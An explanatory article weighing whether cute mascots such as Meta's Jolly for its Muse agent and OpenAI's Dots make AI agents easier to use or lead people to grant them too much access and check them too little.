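# Jolly, the mascot of Meta's Muse, and the use of cute characters to win trust for AI agents

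## What Muse and Jolly are, and why trust is at issue

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It reads and sends email, keeps a calendar, fills in forms on websites and prepares purchases, all through accounts its user has connected. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and about two weeks later gave it a mascot named Jolly, a fuzzy cartoon character with rosy cheeks. Jolly has appeared on billboards, in television advertising and on stage with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

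Jolly matters more than a word processor's mascot would, because an agent like Muse is useful only to the extent that people let it access their inboxes and spend their money. Many people say they would not. The argument over Jolly is about whether a likeable character makes them more willing, and whether it should.

### What Muse does

An AI agent is an AI system that not only answers questions but also carries out tasks for a user, such as sending an email or preparing a purchase. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) compares agents with chatbots using the example of a message from a coworker. A chatbot can help word a reply, while an agent can, at least in theory, receive the message, work out what the user would want to say and send the answer without instructions for each step.

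A conversation with Muse looks like a text thread, either in Meta's Muse app or in WhatsApp. Muse does its work on a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software on Meta's servers. Meta gives each user a separate machine with its own browser. The machine keeps running after the user closes the app, so Muse can continue a task. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse comes back to the user when something changes or when it needs approval.

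*Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) lists Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar and Spotify among the services users can connect, alongside Meta's own social networks. Reading and sending are separate permissions, so a user can let Muse read mail without letting it send any. Muse also stores what it learns about its user. As examples of this, Meta says Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or take account of friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations.

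ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can also phone customer service for its user, and describes other errands that people have shared on social media. One user said that Muse had found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions, and another that it had negotiated a lower internet bill. Others described it returning products and dealing with unpaid parking tickets. People post their successes more readily than their failures, so these accounts show what Muse can do but little about how often it succeeds. The service is for adults only. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Muse launched with a free tier, which Meta expected to be enough for the vast majority of users, and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

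Muse cannot enter a private account until the user connects it or signs in, and some businesses refuse it even then. Two weeks after the launch, Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse and complained that it had not been told in advance that the agent would access its shop (James, 2026, *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience*). Muse users who tried to shop there saw a pop-up warning that "unauthorized AI" violates Amazon's conditions of use. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

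Meta's British partners include Currys, Marks & Spencer, Trainline and easyJet, but a partnership is a poor guide to how much of a person's shopping history Muse can see. At some partners, a customer can connect an account so that Muse can find an existing booking or repeat an order. At others, Muse only navigates the retailer's website, as GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains.

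### One purchase, from request to approval

GeekRadar gives the example of someone who wants a particular pair of shoes in time for a birthday. The user types the request and can then close the app. Muse opens its browser, checks sizes, compares delivery estimates and prepares an order. At the checkout it shows the user the total and waits. This is an approval step, where an agent stops and asks the user to confirm an action, such as a payment.

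If the user agrees, Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link can issue a card number that works only for the approved purchase, and the user's real card number stays hidden from Muse. On sites that support Shop Pay, the payment can instead use the card and address the user has stored with Shopify. Each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method.

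The approval step guards well against purchases the user never wanted, but less well against mistakes in purchases the user did want. GeekRadar points out that the total can look right even when the shoe size is wrong, so the user also has to check the item, the seller and the delivery date. Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex, so Muse asks about the more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has authorised them before. The protection depends on how closely the user looks at each request, and a character that puts people at ease could plausibly make them look more or less closely.

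### The arrival of Jolly and the Dots

Muse launched without Jolly. On 8 September, it let users name their own agent, adjust how it communicates and create an avatar, a picture or animated figure that represents the agent.

Jolly appeared in the week of Meta Connect, which Meta's *News for Developers* lists for 23 and 24 September. A life-size Jolly danced with attendees and helped Zuckerberg demonstrate Muse, according to InternetUA's *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article. By 25 September Meta's employees were promoting the character with suggestive memes, which The A.V. Club covered in *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot*.

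Jolly is fuzzy and egg-shaped, according to 凤凰网's *AI越来越让人害怕，科技公司为什么突然集体开始“卖萌”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same Wall Street Journal article. *Non fatevi intenerire da queste mascotte pucciose* (2026), from the Italian newspaper Il Post, describes its large head, big eyes and plump body. In online advertisements Jolly dresses for the task, wearing a headband and tracksuit to help with a workout or headphones while shopping. In the artwork for the British launch, it carries an umbrella and a Union flag. Spotify and GitHub posted their own versions of Jolly when they connected their services to Muse, and Reason Why's *Meta le pone cara a Muse* describes PayPal, Expedia and Fever using the character to announce their deals with Meta.

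Everyone who passes a billboard sees the Jolly that Meta chose, whereas an avatar belongs to one person's agent and need not look like Jolly. Press coverage often confuses the two. Fortune, for instance, has called Jolly a "customizable" mascot. Il Post reports that the avatar of Victoria Song, a journalist at The Verge, turned into a piece of bread in the shape of a cat. At Connect, Zuckerberg announced Muse Realtime Avatar, which lets people hold live conversations with an avatar of their choosing. The distinction matters when weighing evidence, because a mascot in an advertisement may affect whether someone installs Muse, while an avatar can be present each time the agent asks for something afterwards.

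OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced its own characters, called Dots, on 29 September at DevDay, an event in San Francisco. Dots are agents that keep running in the background and handle work and errands such as scheduling meetings and booking flights. OpenAI presented them as pink, blue, green, yellow and purple figures with names like Iggy, Felipe and Jojo. Some wear berets, bow ties or glasses, and Il Post described four of the shapes as a cloud, a frog, a cone and a heart. Users can change the look and the name, or start without choosing either. In early October Dots was more limited than Muse, because only paying ChatGPT customers could use it and each could have only one agent. According to InternetUA, OpenAI had announced the day before DevDay that it was cancelling the release of its next model because of safety concerns.

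Muse has since spread beyond the United States. It reached Canada on 18 September, as Blake (2026) reported that day in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*. Il Post was therefore out of date on 3 October when it described Muse as available only in the United States. Muse launched in the United Kingdom on 24 November on iOS, Android, the web and WhatsApp, according to Levytam (2026) in *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*. Dots had also launched there by 3 December, when The Media Leader published *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026).

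Muse became available in the European Union on 7 December. Vegvari reported that day that users in Romania and Germany were seeing it in their app stores, although Meta had not yet announced it. Meta's announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026), came out about an hour later. A European Commission spokesperson had confirmed on 30 November that Meta had told the Commission of its plans.

### Fortune's article and the comparison with Clippy

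Sataua (2026) collected several current views of Jolly in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, published in Fortune on 2 October. Her premise was that Meta and OpenAI are betting on friendly characters to make people comfortable giving agents access to their inboxes, calendars and credit cards. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry who founded a public relations firm, told her that the mascots were "entirely marketing".

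Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, took them more seriously. He said people may infer from a cute and friendly character that the agent itself is safe and trustworthy, perhaps before they have had much chance to judge its work. Joseph also saw a practical advantage, since a character gives people an easy way to refer to something technical. He would rather tell someone about his Roomba than about his "autonomous robotic vacuum".

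OpenAI gave Fortune practical reasons for its designs, saying that distinct names and appearances help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, and that animation shows that an agent is busy with a task. Meta did not respond when Fortune asked how it had designed Jolly. The article also says that Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, had objected to both companies' use of characters that appeal to children.

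Clippy was the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office from the 1990s, and many users found it more annoying than helpful. The comparison with Jolly appears only in Fortune's headline and in Joseph's list of earlier cases of technology companies putting a friendly face on their software. The list implies nothing about whether Jolly will share Clippy's fate, and it also includes Siri and Alexa, which are voice assistants with no cartoon character. The other half of the headline, "Meta has given AI a cute face", comes from Zitron, who was mocking the kind of article he thinks the mascot is meant to generate.

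### The trust gap

Fortune's article presents the mascots as an attempt to close a "trust gap". The term here means the difference between the access an agent needs to be useful and the access people are willing to give it. Muse needs to read an inbox to sort it and needs a means of payment to buy shoes, so it can do less each time a user refuses access.

Two surveys give some idea of the reluctance. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026), published three days after Muse launched, reported one by Vogue Business, a fashion trade publication. For the other, the polling company Morning Consult polled 1,300 consumers online for the Wall Street Journal's article on AI mascots.

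| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vogue Business | Would not share card details | 72% |
| Vogue Business | Would withhold their browsing history | 46% |
| Vogue Business | Would not provide location data | 40% |
| Vogue Business | Would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one that knew their tastes and past purchases | 31% |
| Vogue Business | Trust recommendations and summaries from AI chatbots | 24% |
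| Morning Consult | Worry that AI will replace people in their jobs | nearly 70% |
| Morning Consult | Agree that AI poses an existential threat to society | more than half |

The Vogue Business figures come closest to the question, but Fortune gives no sample size for them. Most of the respondents had never used AI when buying fashion or beauty products, so many of their answers were guesses. To "outsource" shopping also suggests giving up the decision, while Muse users approve each order. And a person who would refuse to share card details with an AI system might still accept one that never receives the card number. It's hard to know how many respondents would care about that distinction or believe Meta's account of it.

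Morning Consult's poll measured fear of AI in general. Someone can worry about their job and still let Muse book a dentist's appointment. The poll is better evidence of why companies might want a softer image. *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety* (Lee, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the Wall Street Journal described the aim as making AI assistants "a little more approachable, distinct and trustworthy".

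What people did in September differed from what they had told the surveys. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026) reports that Muse overtook ChatGPT to reach first place in Apple's App Store ten days after its launch. That was 18 September, several days before Connect, so Jolly's debut there cannot explain the rise. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* treated the rise as a success for AI shopping in general, but the trust gap remains. As PYMNTS observed, persuading shoppers to hand an agent their passwords, inbox and payment method will be harder than persuading them to download it.

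Part of the reluctance is about Meta itself. The company has faced years of criticism over its handling of personal information, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined it a record $5 billion. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant quoted by ABC News, wrote that he would not trust Meta with this level of access to a person's information. Meta responds to such doubts with promises about Muse. It says, for example, that it does not share people's conversations with its advertising systems, and that users can opt out of having their interactions train its AI models. For someone who shares Jarrow's view, a more appealing agent would not help, because the objection is to the company.

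### What a character might change

Some of the disagreement over Jolly is about psychology. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. People do it with cars and pets, and a name and a conversational manner make it easy to do with software. Baby schema is the set of infant-like features, such as a large head, big eyes and a round body, that people tend to find cute and want to care for. Il Post finds these features in Jolly, as well as in Pixar's characters and Labubu dolls. Both ideas apply to a talking cartoon, but a synthetic voice can seem human without being cute.

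Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable and safe a system is. Someone who refuses Muse everything wastes time if the agent is dependable, and someone who approves every order at a glance will eventually pay for the wrong shoes if it isn't. By this standard, a mascot that raises trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves the extra trust.

One view is that Jolly is a useful interface, because a name and a face make an unfamiliar kind of software easier to understand and keep track of. Another is that its cuteness makes people less cautious, so they share more with Muse and check its work less than they should. Zitron's view is that Jolly is publicity and matters little to how anyone uses the agent.

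## The view that a character makes an agent easier to understand and use

Mona Sarantakos, a Meta executive, has given the company's clearest reason for giving Muse a character. She says that once she and her colleagues began having long exchanges with the agent, it felt very strange to be talking to a logo or a corporate entity. She also says that designing an avatar and a personality for it was enjoyable and quite natural. Il Post, which quotes her in Italian, points out that an agent with access to someone's mail and calendar has a more continuous and personal relationship with them than ordinary software does.

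Sarantakos was talking about avatars, and her reason does not explain why Meta also wants one fixed character on its billboards. Meta did not answer Fortune's questions about Jolly's design. Anyone defending Jolly as an interface therefore has to rely largely on OpenAI's statements about Dots and outsiders' statements about characters in general.

The comparison Justin Joseph gave Sataua, between "Roomba" and "autonomous robotic vacuum", supports giving an agent a name more than giving it a face. A Roomba is a plain disc, and its name makes it easy to talk about.

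### Codex Pets and the design of Dots

OpenAI says its design team worked with outside partners and wanted something approachable that would not get in the way of work. The team tried abstract shapes, recognisable objects and different textures before settling on a flexible system of shapes, colours and accessories. It drew partly on Codex Pets, a feature of Codex, OpenAI's app in which AI agents write software.

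In May 2026, OpenAI released Codex Pets, small animated figures that float above the other windows on a computer screen. They do no coding, as Engadget's *OpenAI introduces AI-generated pets for its Codex app* explains, and users can turn them off. According to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*, the overlay shows the active task, whether Codex is running, waiting for input or ready for review, and a short line of text about its progress. A programmer can start a job, switch to another program and still see when the agent has stopped to ask something.

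Ben Patterson, who reviewed the pets in PCWorld's *I love my new Codex AI pet* (2026), had this problem. He prefers agents that check with him before high-stakes decisions, but they can sit idle without his noticing while he works in another window. His pet's thought bubble shows a small red clock when an agent needs approval and a green tick when it has finished. He found the pets "surprisingly useful" and felt better informed about what his agents were doing. This also matters for safety, because people have less reason to switch off an approval step if it rarely delays them.

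In a webinar on Codex, an OpenAI presenter also gave a lighter reason for the pets, saying that "shipping joy is one of our values".

### Four jobs a character can do

A character can give users something to address, help them tell several agents apart, show them what an agent is doing, and help newcomers see the agent as a familiar kind of helper. Jolly's defenders need to show that a character does these things better than a simpler design would. To defend Jolly's cuteness, they also need to show that a cute character does them better than a plainer one.

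A name is usually enough to give users something to address. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, called his agent Puck, after the sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, and his review is easy to follow without knowing what Puck looks like. People have talked to Siri and Alexa for years, though neither has a cartoon body. A name and a consistent way of writing would probably remove much of the strangeness Sarantakos felt. In a live video conversation, the user also needs something to look at, but an abstract shape could fill the screen as well as a furry animal could. A Dot can appear as a plain "O" instead of a character, although Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, thought the emphasis was clearly on the "cute, cuddly, colorful faces".

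Users need distinct names or pictures to tell agents apart. Characters work well for this because they can differ in shape, colour and accessories at once, so a user who cannot distinguish red from green can still recognise a character by its beret. They don't need to be cute, since a teapot, a lighthouse and a bicycle would be easier to tell apart than three fuzzy creatures with the same eyes.

Most Dots users do not have this benefit yet. In December, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, each member of an organisation's workspace could create one personal Dot. Voorhees reports that OpenAI plans to allow more, and suspects that the limit is due to server capacity. He wants separate agents so that he can run large projects in parallel, or keep his work apart from his personal errands. Organisations can already use specialist Dots, which OpenAI announced at the launch in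 *Introducing dots*, and Muse users can have several agents. Jolly itself does not provide this benefit, because users would have to go back to reading the labels if every agent looked like the mascot.

Anything that visibly changes can show what an agent is doing. Shape of AI, a guide to designing AI products, suggests a small avatar animation to show that the AI is thinking. It also recommends abstract forms, which are easier to adapt than detailed characters and avoid "false intimacy".

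A status character can even be ugly. Bianchi's *Apocalypse Mascots* are free characters for coding agents, named after H. P. Lovecraft's monsters. They grow eyes when the agent reads the user's files and hands when it edits them, and they keep growing as it uses the web, other apps and copies of itself. A caption keeps count. Although the mascots are a joke, they are also practical, because they look more alarming as the agent does more with its access. Muse users could benefit from a similar reminder, but it would be hard to build into a character designed to look harmless. Jolly's headband and tracksuit suggest that Muse can help with a workout, but they don't show whether it can send email.

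A character is most useful for giving newcomers a familiar idea of a helper. A picture in an advertisement can do this in a second or two, before anyone reads a description. Words can also do it, though, and the character need not be cute. A drawing of a butler would arguably suggest the right relationship better, since people expect a butler to look after them, whereas baby schema makes them want to look after the character.

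In Creative Bloq's *From Microsoft Mico to Apple's Little Finder Guy*, the head of the creative team at the design studio forpeople argues that companies should design a mascot as though they were hiring a person, starting with its job. He thinks the character's behaviour has to suit that job and matters more than its looks. His studio worked on Nomi, a companion built into the cars of the Chinese manufacturer NIO, and made it able to withdraw when the driver is tired or children are asleep. He doubts that adding a face with adoring eyes to an opaque system would earn anyone's loyalty.

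### Three agents in a shared workspace

Suppose two sisters run a catering business and share a workspace with three agents. One answers customers, one orders supplies and one arranges staff shifts. The supplies agent has prepared an order for tablecloths and is waiting for approval. The table compares a plain display with one that uses invented characters.

| Agent's work | Labels and status text | Characters |
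|---|---|---|
| Customer email | "Customers: drafting three replies" | Iris, a blue cloud, is typing |
| Supplies | "Supplies: approve 40 tablecloths, £310" | Otto, a green frog in glasses, is holding up a card |
| Staff shifts | "Shifts: finished" | Bea, a yellow cone, is asleep |

With the plain display, either sister can find out everything she needs by reading three short lines, and so can a temporary worker who has never seen the workspace. But somebody has to read them, and a person answering the phone can easily miss a change from "ordering" to "approve" in a corner of the screen.

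With the characters, a sister glancing at the screen can tell from the frog that the supplies agent needs a response. She can call across the kitchen that Otto is waiting, although "supplies is waiting" is almost as quick to say. The characters become more useful if the business adds a second supplies agent, so that one orders food and the other equipment. The agents' labels would then be longer and more alike, making it easier to type "cancel Friday's order" to the wrong one. Seeing a frog beside the text box might stop her from cancelling the food when she meant to cancel the tablecloths.

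The characters also have drawbacks. The temporary worker has to learn that Otto orders supplies, which the plain label made obvious. The frog's card shows that a decision is needed but not what the decision is, so if Otto has ordered 400 tablecloths, the sisters will find out only by reading the text. The best display would probably put the characters next to the labels and keep the details of the order prominent. Coloured icons would provide many of the same benefits. To test whether faces add anything to the icons, a company could time people and count the messages they send to the wrong agent.

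### People who might otherwise miss a useful tool

The sisters already have agents and know what to use them for. The case for a character is stronger for someone who has never used an agent and would be put off by how technology companies usually describe them.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced on 2 December that Dots had reached subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, gives examples of what such a person might miss. A Dot can notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It can also notice that a recently bought television now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, request a refund. People who find forms and customer service difficult have at least as much to gain as programmers do. If a friendly character persuades some of them to try a tool that works well, they are better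 off. People who don't know they could claim a refund don't complain about missing it, so this benefit is easy to overlook.

Mete Polat, a product designer who has worked at Netflix and Peloton, argues in *What Meta Got Right With Muse* (2026) that Muse has solved this problem. He says nothing in the product is fundamentally new, since agents for technical users had the same core abilities more than a year earlier. In his view, Meta's achievement was to combine those abilities in a form that ordinary people could understand.

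Polat contrasts Muse with ChatGPT, where he complains of having to make ten choices whenever he starts or continues a chat. Users must choose between ChatGPT and Codex, between their own computer and the cloud, and between a chat mode and a work mode, then pick a project and a level of reasoning effort. Muse has one main chat and no model selector. Most importantly for Polat, it gives people a clear mental model of the product as a personal helper with its own computer.

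Picturing the agent as a helper with their own computer lets a newcomer guess correctly that it can visit websites, that it can keep working after the user puts the phone away, and that it cannot read the user's email until someone gives it access. The picture is less useful for predicting mistakes, because an AI system can fail in ways that a human assistant would not, but it is a better starting point than a menu of model names.

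Polat gives cuteness some of the credit. He thinks that the branding of ChatGPT and of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, strikes most people as "sterile and elitist, at best", while Muse's look helps them form a bond with their agent. Some users have enjoyed designing avatars. One made Cilantro, a furry green creature in glasses, and another made Mister Business, three fluffy creatures in a trench coat. Polat finds the personalisation "gimmicky and unnecessary", but adds that he is not a typical user.

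Polat's analysis supports Meta's design more than it supports Jolly. A single chat and a good metaphor would help newcomers whatever the agent looked like. He also points to Meta's advertising business, which can pay for a generous free tier, and free access would attract people even if the agent had a dull logo. Because Muse's popularity has so many possible explanations, it is weak evidence for any one of them.

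Meta tried to make its earlier assistant, Meta AI, feel familiar without giving it a character. *Designing AI products that are future-facing and familiar* (Carr, 2024) describes the approach. Elisabeth Carr, who led design for generative AI at Meta, expected the assistant to be millions of people's first experience of AI. Her team put it in ordinary message threads, marked it with a colourful symbol, and made clear that the user was talking to an AI whose answers could be wrong. This is consistent with Sarantakos's view, because a symbol may work well as a button for asking a question and still seem odd as a partner in a conversation that lasts for weeks.

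A first-time user also has to decide what the agent can access, and well-timed requests for access can help with that more than a character does. Voorhees's Dot began with access only to its own virtual computer and asked for more when a task required it. He says the pacing of these requests made him comfortable expanding what Puck could do.

### Whether a status light would be enough

Patterson's red clock and green tick work as status lights, and a coloured circle in the corner of the screen could give the same two signals without a pet. Hongkiat's *Codex Pets* argues that a floating figure keeps an agent's status in the user's peripheral vision, while an ordinary badge or notification is easier to miss, but a floating circle would stay in view just as well.

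According to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI adds animated pets and config imports to Codex* (2026), users can also click on a pet when it reports something and reply to the agent. This is handy, but a designer could make the circle clickable too.

A better reply is that an indicator works only if people keep it on the screen, and they are more willing to do so if they like it. Patterson gave his pet a permanent place in the corner of his desktop and wished that other apps had one. Simon Willison, a software developer, activated his by accident and found an animated robot that reminded him of Clippy. He then had Codex make him a pelican on a bicycle, which now bounces around his desktop with updates on his tasks. Few people would go to that trouble for a coloured circle. A face may also be easier to notice. In his article *POV*, Kevin Walker, chief creative officer of the design company Buck, connects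 the new AI mascots with the human instinct to find faces in everything.

In this reply, cuteness does have a practical use, but the evidence comes from two technology writers who were enjoying a novelty. The reply also applies only to a character that reports on the agent's work. An avatar beside a Muse chat could do that, for instance by showing that an order is waiting for approval, but Jolly on a billboard does not.

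## The view that cuteness lowers people's guard

Ben Patterson keeps his Codex pet on the screen because he likes it. Jolly's critics worry that this kind of fondness will lead people to give the agent behind a character more access than they would give plainer software, and to check its work less carefully. Most of these critics also distrust Meta, which is a separate objection.

### The argument in four steps

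1. Jolly's baby schema makes people feel warmly towards it.
2. People take their warm feelings as a sign that Muse is safe.
3. They give Muse access, or skip checks, before it has earned that much trust.
4. Meta gains data about them and a place in their daily habits.

The first three steps are claims about psychology, which experiments can test. The third also depends on how reliable and secure Muse is. The fourth is mainly about Meta's incentives. It could be true even if Jolly had no effect on anyone, because Meta benefits when people use Muse for any reason.

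Allen Adamson, a branding consultant quoted by InternetUA, says that it is hard to fear something cute and easier to trust something friendly. He adds that people accept things they have given a name. Adamson was explaining why companies use these characters. He agrees with the critics about how the characters work, but not about whether they are a cause for worry.

Justin Joseph warned Sataua that a cute character may lead people to infer that an agent is safe as well as easy to use. A friendly character is reasonable evidence that a product is easy to use, because a company that takes care with one part of the design has probably taken care with the rest. But it is almost no evidence of safety, since a drawing of Jolly costs the same whether or not the software behind it is secure.

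Joseph also thinks people may treat the agent "less like software and more like a companion". According to bdnews24's *Cute AI mascots* (2026), Tom Roberts, a researcher at the University of Exeter, similarly found that people relate to AI agents much as they do to fictional characters, which can make an unreliable agent seem convincing. An unreliable chatbot may leave a user with a false belief, and an agent may also lead the user to approve a payment because of that belief.

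As an example of the third step, suppose a woman is setting up Muse and can let it read her email, send email, or both. She has never seen it write anything, so on a plain settings page she would let it only read for now. Because she likes her avatar, she allows both. If Muse then sends her landlord a badly worded reply, her fondness for the avatar has harmed her. If it writes well, she has saved time, but only by luck, because the avatar gave her no more reason to trust Muse.

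### What Meta stands to gain

In *The Problem with the Ultimate Trust Meta's Adorable AI Demands*, University of Sydney researchers Bailo and Nicholls (2026) say that Meta's business has relied on habit for two decades, with notifications and endless feeds turning "checking Facebook" into a reflex. They see Muse as an attempt to build a new reflex, in which people hand over a chore instead of scrolling. They think a cute agent with a name, consulted throughout the day, could become a stronger habit than a feed.

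They also describe how the habit might grow. Each successful transaction builds a little more trust, and Muse's settings let users change how often the agent has to ask permission. Some of this trust is justified, since a person whose agent has ordered the right groceries twenty times has good reason to stop checking the orders. The danger is that they also stop checking its emails, even though ordering groceries correctly is very little evidence that it handles email well.

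The comparison with Facebook is imperfect, because someone may gain nothing from an hour of scrolling, whereas an agent that cancels a subscription saves its user money. People can still delegate too much to an agent, but the harm would come more from mistakes and lost privacy than from wasted time.

Bailo and Nicholls expect Meta to gain in two other ways. If agents become people's main way of using the internet, owning a popular one would protect Meta from rival companies' agents. An agent could also learn more about its users than a social network does, and its owner could sell that information to advertisers. Meta says it keeps Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, so the second gain is a prediction about what it might do later. Il Post reports that Meta can already use data from Muse to train its AI models, after removing identifying details.

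None of this requires a mascot, so Jolly affects Meta's incentives only if it attracts people who would otherwise not have used Muse, or keeps people using it for longer.

Ryan Calo, a co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, has described a related problem with cute robots in the home. The lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) quotes his reminder that "someone else designed and controls" the robot. People who become fond of a character may forget the company behind it, which decides what happens to their data.

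### Jolly and Meta's image

AJ Dellinger, a writer at Gizmodo, sees Meta itself as the whole problem. In *Don’t Believe His Lies*, Dellinger (2026) warns against letting the company "chibi-wash its image". Chibi is a Japanese style of drawing characters with big heads and small bodies, and "chibi-wash" works like "greenwash". He thinks Jolly is helping people forget why they distrusted Meta, and calls it a "furry front man" for a company that collects enormous amounts of personal data.

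Dellinger is most worried about Muse Charm, a small device that Zuckerberg presented at Connect. It fits on a keychain and lets people talk to their agent without a phone. Dellinger compares it to a Tamagotchi, the virtual pet of the 1990s, and calls it a Trojan horse. He thinks few people have enough spare money to need an agent that shops for them, but almost anyone might play with a cute pet and so get used to carrying an always-on AI system.

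He also suggests that Meta may not need people to use Muse much, because they could sign up, play with it for a while and forget about it, leaving their permissions in place. This worry is more specific than his complaint about Meta's image, and it would apply even to people who aren't very fond of Jolly and only try Muse for a few minutes out of curiosity.

Technology journalist Karl Bode jokes about the contrast between Jolly and Meta in the subtitle of *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess* (2026): "Authoritarian-friendly mass surveillance has never been more adorable". Most of the article is about Muse's security and Meta's past conduct. Like Dellinger, Bode gives readers reasons to distrust Meta but no evidence that Jolly has changed anyone's behavior.

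Sarah Saska, who studies technology and society, says that technology companies emphasise AI's power and unsolved safety problems to investors, regulators and researchers, but present the same technology to consumers as friendly, fun and low in risk. Her comments appear in *Meta、OpenAI為AI助理添吉祥物 專家憂用戶信任度過高* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese article based on reporting by Vogue Business. OpenAI did something close to what she describes when it introduced the Dots a day after cancelling a model over safety concerns. Both descriptions can be true, but someone deciding whether to connect their inbox to an AI agent needs to hear both.

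In *Meta's new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised* (Creative Bloq, 2026), Natalie Fear finds the character patronising. Muse is for adults, and some adults dislike being addressed as children even if it does them no harm. Her reaction is weak evidence against the second step of the argument, because people who feel patronised by a character are unlikely to lower their guard. Cuteness may make some people more trusting and others more suspicious, and an average across all users would hide both effects.

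### Victoria Song and the cat-shaped bread

Victoria Song's experience with Muse fits the argument better than any other example critics have offered. Song, who writes for The Verge, distrusts Meta and had long avoided telling AI systems about her health. Muse had been reading her email, and her avatar turned into the cat-shaped bread based on what it found. Il Post reports that she then gave in and began to share more, partly to see how the agent's advice would change. She called it "sinister" how easily Jolly wins over even people who distrust Meta.

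Her account shows that a well-informed sceptic can start sharing more with her agent soon after it gets an appealing avatar, and can keep doing so even after she notices. Well-informed users, as well as naive ones, therefore have reason to worry.

Song's experience can't show that cuteness was the cause. The avatar was personal as well as cute, and she may have responded to the feeling that the agent knew her. She was also curious about the advice, and trying things out is part of a technology journalist's job. People also tend to relax with a product as they get used to it. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give some users a cute avatar based on their email, others an equally cute one chosen at random, and others a plain symbol, then compare what they shared.

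Song gave Muse access to her email before the bread appeared, so the bread cannot explain why she did. Many people's inboxes contain appointment reminders and pharmacy receipts, so letting an agent read their email may reveal more about their health than anything they later type to it.

It is also not clear that Song made a mistake, since an agent that knows about an allergy can give better advice about dinner. Whether she was right to share depends on how useful the advice was and how well Meta protects the information, and her feelings about the bread are a poor guide to either. One journalist's experience also doesn't show how many users would do the same. Studies of what people disclose to cute or humanlike systems are better evidence of that.

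### Cuteness as a dark pattern in home robots

Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell made a similar argument about robots in a 2019 paper, *Cuteness as a "Dark Pattern" in Home Robots*. "Dark pattern" is another name for a deceptive pattern, and they define it as the use of design and behavioural psychology to deceive the user. Most earlier work on dark patterns was about screens. Lacey and Caudwell argue that the cuteness of home robots also qualifies, for three reasons:

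- It emphasises short-term gains over long-term decisions.
- It deprives people of conscious agency while they are interacting with the robot.
- It produces an emotional response for the purpose of collecting emotional data.

Lacey and Caudwell had explained much of the reasoning in 2017, in an article for The Conversation about companion robots such as Jibo and Kuri. These robots were connected to the internet, and the new generation was meant to recognise the faces and voices of family and friends. Lacey and Caudwell noticed that designers had limited every robot they studied. Some had no limbs, some couldn't speak and some couldn't move, although the pair thought engineers could have built one with all these abilities. The limitations made the robots look weak and in need of help, so that owners would feel in charge and accept them as members of the family. Meanwhile, the robots would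 have unprecedented access to the household's personal data.

Luke Stark, a scholar of digital media, argues that people guard their privacy less as they feel more warmly about their devices. The philosopher Simon May has a similar view of cute things in general. According to *I nuovi agenti AI sono troppo carini per essere innocui* (Sessa, 2026), May thinks that their vulnerability disarms people, and that they can influence people effectively because they seem powerless.

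Lacey and Caudwell's paper is an argument about design and did not measure how owners behaved. Sessa describes a 2024 University of Oslo study that comes closer to testing whether cuteness lowers people's guard. It compared 50 people's reactions to three robots: a toy dinosaur called PLEO, a humanoid with a childlike look called Pepper, and the mechanical-looking TIAGo. They thought PLEO, the cutest, respected privacy the most. But the robots differed in much more than cuteness. People might reasonably expect a toy dinosaur to collect less information than a large machine, so they may have been judging the type of robot rather than responding to its cuteness.

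Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham (2024) applied the idea to software in *When it's Cute but also Dark*, a study of the online farming game FarmVille 3. They found cuteness throughout the game's design and suggest that it may be an effective dark pattern, but they did not study players.

Lacey and Caudwell's argument about weakness applies even better to Muse than to robots. The robot Jibo couldn't carry anything, so its helpless look was partly accurate. Jolly looks just as harmless, but Muse can send email and prepare purchases.

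Their concern about long-term decisions also applies well here. Sessa points out that people who enjoy choosing a name and an avatar may lose sight of what they are giving the agent access to. That access can last for years after the few minutes spent choosing an avatar. Lacey and Caudwell themselves observe that the appeal of cute products is notoriously short-lived. They cite the design researcher Jonathan Chapman, who likens a cute object to a film that keeps repeating an incredible opening line. If users got bored of Jolly, it would have less influence on their later decisions, but any permissions they had granted in the first week would still be in place.

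The point about conscious agency is weaker for Muse. A home robot with a camera can record guests who never agreed to it, whereas Muse users connect their own accounts. The approval step applies to sending emails as well as to paying, according to PPC Land, so even a user charmed by the avatar is shown a request before Muse does either.

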